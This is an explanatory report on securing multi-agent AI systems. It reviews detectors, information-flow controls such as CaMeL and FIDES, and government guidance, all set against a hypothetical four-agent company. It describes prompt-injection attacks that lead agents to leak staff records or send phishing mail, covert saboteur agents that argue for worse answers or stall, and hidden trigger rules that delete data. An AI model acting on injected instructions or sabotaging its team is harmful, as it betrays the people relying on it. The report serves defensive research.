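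CERT-In called the weaknesses "conventional", which is another reason for some optimism. They included passwords and keys left in source code, configuration files and the histories of public code repositories, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). A company can search for exposed keys and replace them before anyone uses them, without recognising an AI agent at work.

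This would have helped the Indian organisations more than it would help the four-agent company, where no key leaked and every agent used its own account. The company's best clue is one unfamiliar address in the outgoing mail log. Whether anyone follows it up depends largely on how many other unfamiliar addresses appear there that day.

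## How well detectors for agent networks work

Researchers have built detectors that examine the whole network of agents to catch attacks that no single message reveals. They analyze information including who messaged whom, what the messages contained and how each agent's output compares with the other agents' output.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, represent a team as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Their detector works in five steps:

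1. After each round of conversation, the software draws every agent as a node and every channel between two agents as an edge from sender to receiver.
2. A text model converts each agent's replies, and the messages on each edge, into vectors. A vector is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the messages it received and the vectors of the agents that sent them. It repeats this several times, so agents further away also have some influence.
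4. A classifier turns each updated vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. The software cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it flags, so their colleagues stop receiving their messages in the next round.

The detector learns from conversations with the hostile agents labelled. Wang and colleagues generated these conversations with GPT-4o-mini, telling some agents to talk the others into a wrong answer, to pass on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, or to argue from false records in their memory. They tested the detector on five models, all now old, with the agents connected in a chain, a tree, a star or a random graph.

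The main measure was the share of agents that behaved wrongly or harmfully after three rounds. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the defence lowered this share by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the network. The measure also counts ordinary mistakes. In one chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, 29 percent were already wrong in the opening round. After three more rounds, the share was 46 percent without the defence and 27.5 percent with it. The detector stopped the error from spreading, but it can't prevent the initial mistakes because it reads messages only after agents have written them.

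The detector, trained on teams of eight agents, also worked on larger teams without retraining. In a team of 65, it cut the share of misled agents from 51 to 12 percent.

Results for tool attacks were much less consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the training conversations, the defence cut the share of misled agents from 26–48 percent to about 3–4 percent. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four networks when the defence was on. Wang and colleagues don't explain the increase. They conclude that the detector generalises across models, which holds for the multiple-choice questions but not for tool attacks.

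The paper reports that the detector recognised attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy in CAMEL, a framework in which agents play different roles. It gives no false positive rate, and accuracy can mislead without one. If three of eight agents are hostile, a detector that never flags any agent is still 62.5 percent accurate, because it is right about the other five.

### Learning from normal conversations

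Few companies have labelled recordings of attacks on their own agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that can be trained without them, using only normal conversations. It represents each agent as a vector that reflects the agent's own reply, its neighbours' replies and the average of the whole team. During training, the software adds random noise to some of these vectors to imitate compromised agents, and the model learns to place normal vectors close together and the altered ones far away.

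In use, the detector gives each agent a suspicion score:

score = −(average similarity between this agent's vector and every vector in the team)

Suppose three of eight agents are hostile. Similarity is 0.9 between agents on the same side, 0.2 between agents on opposite sides, and 1 between an agent and itself.

- Honest agent: (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65, so the score is −0.65
- Hostile agent: (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.475, so the score is −0.475

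The hostile agents have the higher scores, so the software cuts their links.

Miao and colleagues compared their detector with G-Safeguard on GPT-4o-mini teams. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hostile agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The ranges cover the four network shapes.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
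|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common-sense questions | 99–100% | 75–86% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 99% | 84–86% |
| Wrong answers, school mathematics | 98–99% | 60–76% |
| Hidden instructions in tool output | 98–100% | 80–94% |
| False records from a product-recommendation test | 99–100% | 77–89% |
| False records, common-sense questions | 94–96% | 73–76% |
| The same false records, with G-Safeguard trained only on wrong-answer attacks | 60–64% | 73–79% |

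The last two rows matter most for a company that can't predict how an attacker will behave. G-Safeguard was nearly perfect at detecting false records when its training included them, but only slightly better than guessing when it didn't. BlindGuard was trained without real attacks of any type, so its result barely changed. The comparison comes from BlindGuard's developers. It covers only one switch between attack types, and the drop could be smaller or larger for others.

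Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUC above 80 percent, but it reached 80 percent in only 12 of the 24 settings. On false records, comparing the original text vectors without training a model did nearly as well as BlindGuard, with an AUC of 71 to 75 percent. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from hostile agents writing text unlike that of the other agents.

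The main results don't include a false positive rate. Every team had exactly three compromised agents, and the software always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, so each time it missed a compromised agent, it cut off an honest one. In a team of eight, which has five honest agents, one such error is a false positive rate of 20 percent. In a team with no compromised agents, the same rule would cut off three honest agents every time.

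A more realistic variant flags only agents that score above a fixed threshold. In most settings, it held attacks to levels similar to those under the three-agent rule. For false records in star and random networks, however, 15 to 16 percent of agents were misled, compared with about 9 percent under the three-agent rule. Miao and colleagues don't report how many honest agents the variant flagged.

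Running the detector added about two seconds to a three-round conversation that took 32 seconds. Attackers who adapt to a detector can lower its detection rate, although the one simple adaptation that Miao and colleagues tried had little effect.

These figures are for early versions. In 2026, several of the same researchers produced a successor that looks for anomalies at two levels and is meant to explain its alarms.

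### Following the path of a task

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes both agents and tools in its graph, so that a monitor can follow a task from the first input to the final action. Before the system starts, a language model reads the agents' roles and permissions and drafts lists of normal and risky paths, which security experts correct. While the agents work, the monitor checks each agent, each message and the path so far. If a path looks risky, the monitor rechecks every step with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing wrong with any step, it refers the case to a person.

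He and colleagues first considered treating every unlisted path as a possible attack, but they expected too many false alarms. That expectation is consistent with how much agents' harmless behaviour varies.

In a test on an email assistant whose three agents sort, summarise and answer mail, the monitor detected two attacks. One email made the answering agent send out false information in the user's name, and another made it request private calendar details. Legitimate mail follows the same paths through the assistant, so the monitor had to judge the content of the messages and the recipient's address. The theft from the four-agent company is hard to detect for the same reason.

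The monitor also caught an attack on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents, in which a request for a summary contained hostile code. He and colleagues chose these cases as demonstrations and give no detection rate or false positive rate, so the cases show that a monitor can trace an attack through several agents, but not how often it would succeed. He and colleagues also assume that nobody can compromise the monitor, which is optimistic because the monitor is a language model that reads the attacker's text.

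Having a language model read every message is slow. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes filtering messages with fast rules first, then with a language model. It also proposes checks for patterns that appear only across several messages, such as repeated probing for personal information.

### Agents that stay fluent and do the work badly

An agent can do a lot of damage without writing anything that looks hostile. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed one such agent in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. It kept to its role and wrote helpful-sounding messages while arguing for a defensible but inferior answer, shifting the team towards a slightly different question, presenting false information as common knowledge, or prolonging the discussion.

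The agent teams worked on six sets of tasks, with 100 questions for each combination of task set and team structure. The researchers measured the damage on all six sets but tested their detector only on conversations about general-knowledge questions.

| Behaviour | Largest fall in accuracy | Hostile agents found | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior answers | 16 points | 74–78% | 81–84% |
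| Shifted question | 33 points | 66–70% | 77–79% |
| False information | 29 points | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Delay | 7 points | 56–64% | 75–78% |

The 33-point fall occurred in a programming task, where a team without a coordinator went from 84 to 51 percent correct. With a coordinator, the same behaviour lowered the score by 16 points. A coordinator limits how far one worker can redirect the others, though a compromised coordinator would presumably do more harm.

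Delay hardly affected the answers, but it raised token use by 15 to 83 percent. It was also the hardest behaviour to detect, probably because thorough agents write long messages too. A company might find this attack sooner by checking its spending records than by reading the conversation.

The detector uses a six-trait model of human personality to profile each agent from its tone, reasoning and behaviour. It then looks for changes and asks the agents follow-up questions. It did much better on two obvious attacks, in which the hostile agent stated invented facts or had an openly malicious personality, than on four subtler behaviours. Its F1 score, which combines the two detection columns in the table, was above 89 percent for the obvious attacks in teams with a coordinator. For the subtler behaviours, it ranged from 65 to 81 percent.

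Xie and colleagues give no false positive rate, but their percentages allow an estimate. The percentages are consistent with 80 hostile agents and 12 to 16 wrongly accused honest agents per setting. If each team had five honest members, the false positive rate would be 3 to 4 percent, and it would be higher if teams were smaller. When attacks are rare, even a rate of 0.1 percent can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

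Removing a wrongly flagged agent deprives the team of a worker. Removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by about 10 points in several knowledge and arithmetic settings, but lowered it in the programming task under every team structure. On that task, reminding the flagged agent of its assignment raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A reminder also does less harm if the agent was wrongly flagged, but it would be a poor response to suspected data theft because the agent keeps its access.

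### From test teams to a working company

In the graph tests and in *Who's the Mole?*, the agents mostly worked on the same question, so an agent that argued for a different answer stood out. In the four-agent company, the records agent returns tables and the notifier writes emails, so their texts differ even when neither agent is compromised. BlindGuard's score could mark an agent as suspicious only because its job is unusual. G-Safeguard's results in CAMEL suggest that a detector trained on labelled examples can handle some variety in roles, but those agents still answered shared multiple-choice questions.

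Detectors can also act too late. G-Safeguard examines the team at the end of a round and limits the damage in later rounds. The theft of staff records needs only one pass through the company's agents, so the email has already been sent when the round ends. To stop it, the detector would have to run before each handover, when it has less of the conversation to judge from.

Detectors that label agents as hostile or honest also fit this attack poorly, because all four of the company's agents are honest and the hostile text came from a stranger's email. Cutting off the mail reader would stop the theft, but also the manager's morning summary. Flagging the single message that asked for staff records would be more useful, and SentinelAgent comes closer to this because it checks individual messages.

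The models used in these tests also make the defences look more effective than they would be today. In an earlier test by Microsoft Research, smaller models such as GPT-4o were highly vulnerable to prompt injections that Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always resisted. When agents already resist most obvious attacks, a defence has fewer left to prevent, and the attacks that still succeed are more likely to resemble the subtle ones that Xie and colleagues' detector often missed.

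### Agents as each other's monitors

A company could rely on its agents to notice when something is wrong instead of adding a separate detector. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether agents look out for problems beyond their own assignments. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and no attacker. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent doing the whole job.

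One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams usually made worse choices for patients than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use a model's capability, or how safely it works alone, to predict how a team will behave.

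Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once an agent had noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They tested the explanation by calculating how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing:

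| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra cases not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

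The three behaviours account for most of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's advantage. They explain almost none of the document's effect, which seems to come from each programmer making more cautious decisions. The group chat's gain was small and could be due to chance.

The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours after learning how well each program had performed. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each label. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

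Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. In the four-agent company, the records agent checks the manager's rights and the notifier checks that it has an address. No agent is responsible for checking whether staff records should go to that address, so a safety lead with that job would fill a gap.

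Srinivasan and colleagues tested cooperative agents, so their results don't show that a lead agent would catch a compromised one. A lead that reads only the other agents' reports could be misled, as Wang and Mannby's orchestrators were, so it would need to see the original email and the outgoing message. A compromised lead would be more dangerous than a compromised worker, because it can change every agent's work.

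Some agents start watching for attacks without being assigned to do so. Microsoft Research found that a small fraction of the agents on its platform adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread. *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, a blog post about the study, describes an agent that began posting warnings about suspicious activity although it had only general instructions to protect its principal. Another example is a privacy manifesto that other agents later echoed.

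However, agents on the same platform also spread the false warning about an innocent colleague. Warnings would be more reliable if agents had to cite, for each one, a message or log entry that other agents could check.

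## Controls that limit harm when detection fails

Some compromises will get past every detector, so a company also needs controls that work when nobody has noticed anything wrong. If an attacker controls one of the four agents, the value of each control depends on what that agent can still do.

The most dependable controls are outside the model. Matsuoka cites a study in which attackers who adapted to their target defeated most of twelve prompt-level defences more than 90 percent of the time. Separate software can decide whether to send an email by comparing the recipient and the data with a rule that the model can't change, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

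### Limits on what an agent can reach

A company can give each agent a credential that gives access only to what the current task needs and expires soon afterwards. A stolen one-hour token is much less useful to an attacker than the tokens in the Drift theft, which worked for at least ten days.

ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports that CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends short-lived credentials and tokens that name both the agent and its user. In the four-agent company, such a token would name the records agent and the manager, who is allowed to see the records, so the theft would still succeed. Tying the credential to the task works better. The manager's morning question needs only names and departments, so its credential could cover just the open part of the database, and the attacker would have to wait until she asked about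 salaries.

Paul and Nandy tested narrow permissions on their six agents. When each agent had only the tools for its role, every observed attempt to use a tool outside that role failed. But attacks through tool output fell only from 43 to 34 percent, and attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31 percent. A compromised agent can still misuse its own tools and ask other agents to use theirs.

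Lists of permitted destinations limit where data can go. A list of permitted web domains blocked every theft in *Silent Egress*, although EchoLeak got data out through a permitted service. The four-agent company would also need a list of permitted email recipients. If the software added everyone who wrote to the shared inbox, the attacker could join the list by sending an email. Having staff approve each address would keep the attacker off the list, but new applicants would wait longer for a reply.

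Checks also need to run late enough to catch tampering. The fake Postmark connector added its hidden recipient after the agent had written the email, so a check on the agent's request would have found nothing wrong. The company would need to check recipients at the mail server, after the last piece of software that an attacker might control.

### Proof of who sent a message

With cryptographic identity, each agent signs its messages with its own private key, much as DKIM signs a company's mail. Microsoft recommends this for high-risk systems and says orchestrators should reject any role that an agent claims without proof. These measures stop an outsider from posing as the records agent, but a compromised records agent can still sign harmful messages.

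Paul and Nandy combined signatures with a provenance record that listed the agent that started a message, the task it belonged to and every agent that had contributed. Attacks through messages fell from 31 to 2.8 percent. According to the paper, this is because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but that doesn't explain why attacks through a compromised agent's replies would fail, since the agent would sign those replies itself. The attackers in this test controlled only the content that agents read, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who controls a signing agent.

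In the theft from the four-agent company, a provenance record would show that the request for staff records began with a stranger's email. The record can stop the theft only if software outside the agents writes it and checks it before the notifier acts.

Paul and Nandy also tested filters on every message and a detector for unusual communication. They report that all four defences together cut overall attack success from 31.2 to 4.2 percent, but their figures for the separate attack categories give 3.2 percent when weighted the same way as the starting rate. The defences added about 0.2 seconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. The filter's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3 percent, which would wrongly block many messages in a busy system.

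### Limits on spread, and quarantine

A hop limit attaches a counter to each chain of messages. The software lowers the counter at every handover and drops the message when the counter reaches zero. A limit of three would have stopped Microsoft Research's relay message halfway through its first six-hop circuit. The software must keep the counter when an agent rewords the message, or a compromised agent could reset the count by writing a new message.

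A rate limit reduces the number of agents that a compromised agent can contact. If 30 percent of contacted agents comply, cutting contacts from five to two lowers the growth factor from 1.5 to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out after reaching 2.5 agents on average.

These limits do little against the theft of staff records, which needs only a few handovers and one email. A cap on how much restricted data an email can contain would at least reduce the loss.

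Quarantine cuts an agent off from its credentials and the agents it works with. It normally follows an alarm, but a company can also use it by default. The company can hold new add-ons and outside files in a separate area until someone checks them, and reset every agent on a schedule.

A reset has to cover everything that could preserve the compromise. Matsuoka's recommendations include clearing the current context, rebuilding memory from entries with known sources, restoring start-up files from signed copies, and replacing credentials. He also recommends recording where each memory entry came from and preventing untrusted content from creating rules or approvals. With thorough weekly resets, a false note could influence an agent for at most seven days, unless the attacker planted it again.

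### Separating the agent that reads from the one that acts

The four-agent company already partly separates reading from acting, since the mail reader can't send email. This didn't prevent the theft, because the orchestrator read the attacker's request in the summary and acted on it.

In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation between two models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends their system, describes how it works:

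1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. Separate software runs the program. When a step involves understanding an email, the second model reads it and returns the requested information.
3. The software stores that information with labels that record its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policy.

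This is a form of information-flow control, which tracks data through a system and restricts where it can go. To answer the manager's question, the program might read the inbox, summarise it and look up the right department. The stranger's email could make the summary false, but it couldn't add a step that sends out salaries.

According to Matsuoka, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat work, with its security property in place. Some tasks are difficult because the planning model has to write the program before it receives any data. For example, if the manager asks the system to do whatever the emails require, the model can't plan the steps in advance.

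### FIDES: labels and rules for each action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose each step as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other listing who may read it.

When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. Suppose the manager and a payroll clerk may read a staff record, while the manager and a recruiter may read an applicant's email. Only the manager may read text that draws on both.

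The software can then apply two rules before an action:

1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
2. Data may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The theft of staff records breaks both rules, because a stranger's email prompted it and the recipient has no right to the data. Enforcing both would also stop the manager from sending staff records to an insurer that wasn't on the list of readers. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's command line, describes a looser policy that requires an action to satisfy only one rule. The manager could then release the records on her own instruction, but a stranger's email still couldn't trigger their release.

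However, the looser policy would allow the phishing email to the job applicant. That email contains nothing she isn't allowed to read, so it satisfies the second rule even though an attacker prompted it. To stop phishing, a company has to enforce the first rule for outgoing mail.

If the model read an untrusted email directly, the first rule would block every consequential action it chose afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name and showing the model only that name. The model can pass the stored email to a tool, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about it.

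The second model's answer could still carry an attack, so FIDES can restrict what form the answer takes. If the only possible answers are yes and no, an attacker can at most change one to the other. A company might accept that risk for adding a meeting to a calendar but not for releasing salaries.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after checking them by hand. They had also labeled as untrusted, in advance, every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers would use, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

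The rules prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Set-up with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES therefore completed about 40 percent fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of these failures were intentional, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, though both models are now old.

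### Why protecting each agent separately isn't enough

CaMeL's original design covers one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each their own CaMeL protection, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

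The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the planted request, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that in any system with a source of untrusted data and at least two agents that call each other as tools, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. They assume that agents can pass results to one another, which is usually why a system has several agents.

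Separate protection can still stop some attacks. It blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials because the database agent's program had no step for opening the private table. In the four-agent company, the orchestrator might include the mail summary when it asks the records agent which department should respond. The attacker could then make the records agent fetch salaries. The salaries would reach no one beyond the manager unless her request also involved sending an email, because the orchestrator's program would otherwise have no step for the notifier.

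Multi-CaMeL, designed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, splits each message one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of stored values. It rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instruction and the names of the values, but not their contents. Labels stay attached to the values, so a policy can track data throughout the system.

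They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks per model and set-up:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only about nine attacks succeeded across all five models with separate protection, so the proof is a stronger reason than these rates to adopt multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

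Separate protection lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. This kind of protection therefore seems to reduce task completion less when the models are better.

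The guarantee covers systems where an orchestrator calls other agents, but not systems where agents share memory or message each other freely. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes. The current software also misses some indirect influences on a value, so it could treat an untrusted value as trusted. The tests used no rules about who may read data, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.

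*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that in CaMeL, a value loses its labels once it enters a model's conversation, for example through a summary. The paper's system, TACIT, never shows the agent secret data in plain form and checks the agent's code before running it.

A compromised agent can also still mislead the manager with a false report, even though these defences stop it from giving orders to other agents. FIDES, for example, assumes that tool descriptions and the agent's set-up are trustworthy, so it might not stop a tool like the fake Postmark connector.

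### Finding the smallest set of controls that works

An attack may have several routes, and a control that blocks one can leave the others open. Matsuoka uses cut sets to find combinations of controls that block every route. A cut set is a group of conditions chosen so that every route depends on at least one of them, so removing them all stops the attack. The set is minimal if leaving any one condition in place would reopen a route.

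His example is a hidden rule that sits in many agents until a trigger makes them delete data. Every version of the attack needs six conditions. The rule must exist, survive until needed and receive its trigger. The agents must have authority to delete, valuable data must be within their reach, and recovery must fail. The rule can affect many agents in three ways, each with further conditions:

| Route | Further conditions |
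|---|---|
| The rule comes with a model or add-on | Wide distribution of the infected product and of the trigger |
| The rule enters memory later | Wide distribution of the poisoned memory and of the trigger |
| Agents infect each other | Spread between agents |

Removing any one of the six shared conditions blocks all three routes. If the company can't guarantee that, it has to work through the further conditions:

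1. It must block spread between agents, because that is the third route's only further condition.
2. The first two routes both need the trigger to reach many agents, so blocking its distribution closes both. This gives the cut set {trigger distribution, spread between agents}.
3. If the company can't block the trigger, it must block infected products and poisoned memory separately. This gives {infected products, poisoned memory, spread between agents}.

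A company that only scans new models and add-ons would leave two routes open. Protected offline backups alone could prevent the large-scale outcome, although some agents might still delete data before the company restored it.

The method works only if every route is listed and the controls work fully. Matsuoka warns that a list of permissions doesn't count as a control if the model decides whether to obey it. In the four-agent company, a reliable check on outgoing mail would stop the theft if email were the only way to send data out. If the mail reader could also open web pages, the company would need to control web requests too.

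### Human approval

Human approval can stop attacks that no rule anticipated. The manager knows that the insurer needs a benefits file and that a stranger shouldn't receive everyone's identity numbers. If she sees the actual recipient and data before the email goes out, she can block it even if every agent has been misled.

Nguyen and colleagues describe how people are more likely to approve requests out of habit when a system has several agents, because one task in a five-agent system can produce five requests. A short summary can also hide the risk, since "Update customer record" might mean a direct change to a live database. Their catalogue also includes systems that approve a request automatically when nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit one on a Friday evening.

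Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the actual tool calls and setting stricter approval requirements for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many people. Fixed rules should decide when to ask for approval, so that a hijacked model can't skip this step. Microsoft also suggests monitoring how often requests arrive, because a sudden increase may be an attempt to wear people down. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing requests that aren't answered in time and requiring several approvers for critical actions.

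Neither source measures how much these changes help. For the four-agent company, the most promising arrangement is probably for software to handle routine mail and ask the manager only when restricted data would go to a new address. She would see far fewer requests and could check each one properly.

### The controls in the four-agent company

The table shows how each control, used alone, would affect the attack that begins with a stranger's email. The entries are judgements based on how the controls work, because nobody has tested them all on the same system.

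| Control | Theft of staff records | Phishing of applicants | Spread to other agents | Slower service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for each task | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected |
| Recipient list kept by hand | Stopped | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Cryptographic identity | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Unaffected |
| Hop and rate limits | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
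| Weekly reset of all agents | Unaffected | Unaffected | Reduced | Reduced |
| Provenance records that no software checks | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Information-flow control across all agents, with both rules | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Reduced |
| Human approval of outside email | Reduced | Reduced | Unaffected | Unaffected |

"Stopped" applies only if the company has set up the control correctly and left no way around it. Information-flow control reduces phishing but doesn't stop it, because the attacker's text could still influence the wording of a reply the manager asked for. It prevents other agents from following instructions in outside text, but it doesn't stop an intruder with a stolen password. The email could also contain a puzzle that keeps the reading model busy, so the company would still need budgets and deadlines.

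### What governments and OWASP recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, and partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its central advice, as quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

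This supports accepting some lost tasks in return for stronger limits. The guidance also includes a warning that agents with too many privileges can make a single compromise worse, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*.

ASD (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and restrict them to low-risk tasks. The four-agent company doesn't follow this advice, because its agents handle salaries and identity numbers while reading mail from strangers. The simplest way to comply would be to remove the restricted part of the database from the system, which would prevent the theft without new technology.

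Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the guidance also calls for continuous authentication and a distinct identity for each agent. These measures help investigators identify which agent acted.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions. Microsoft's testers often got past human approval, so companies should treat the design of approval requests as part of the control. In July, ASD (2026) added that monitoring may include ways to interrupt or halt an agent, which would help once someone notices a problem.

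OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, focuses more on specific threats. Its list for agents includes tool misuse, false identities, poisoned communication between agents and abuse of the protocols that connect them, according to ADAPT. jcmunera's *Joint agency AI guidance* reports that the government guidance recommends using OWASP's material to plan for attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against their list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's had the highest coverage score, at 65.3 percent. They also report that no framework covered a majority of any threat category, so that score isn't the share of threats OWASP's framework handles well. Data leakage was among the weakest areas, with an average score of 1.34 across the frameworks, below the minimum of 2 the researchers expected.
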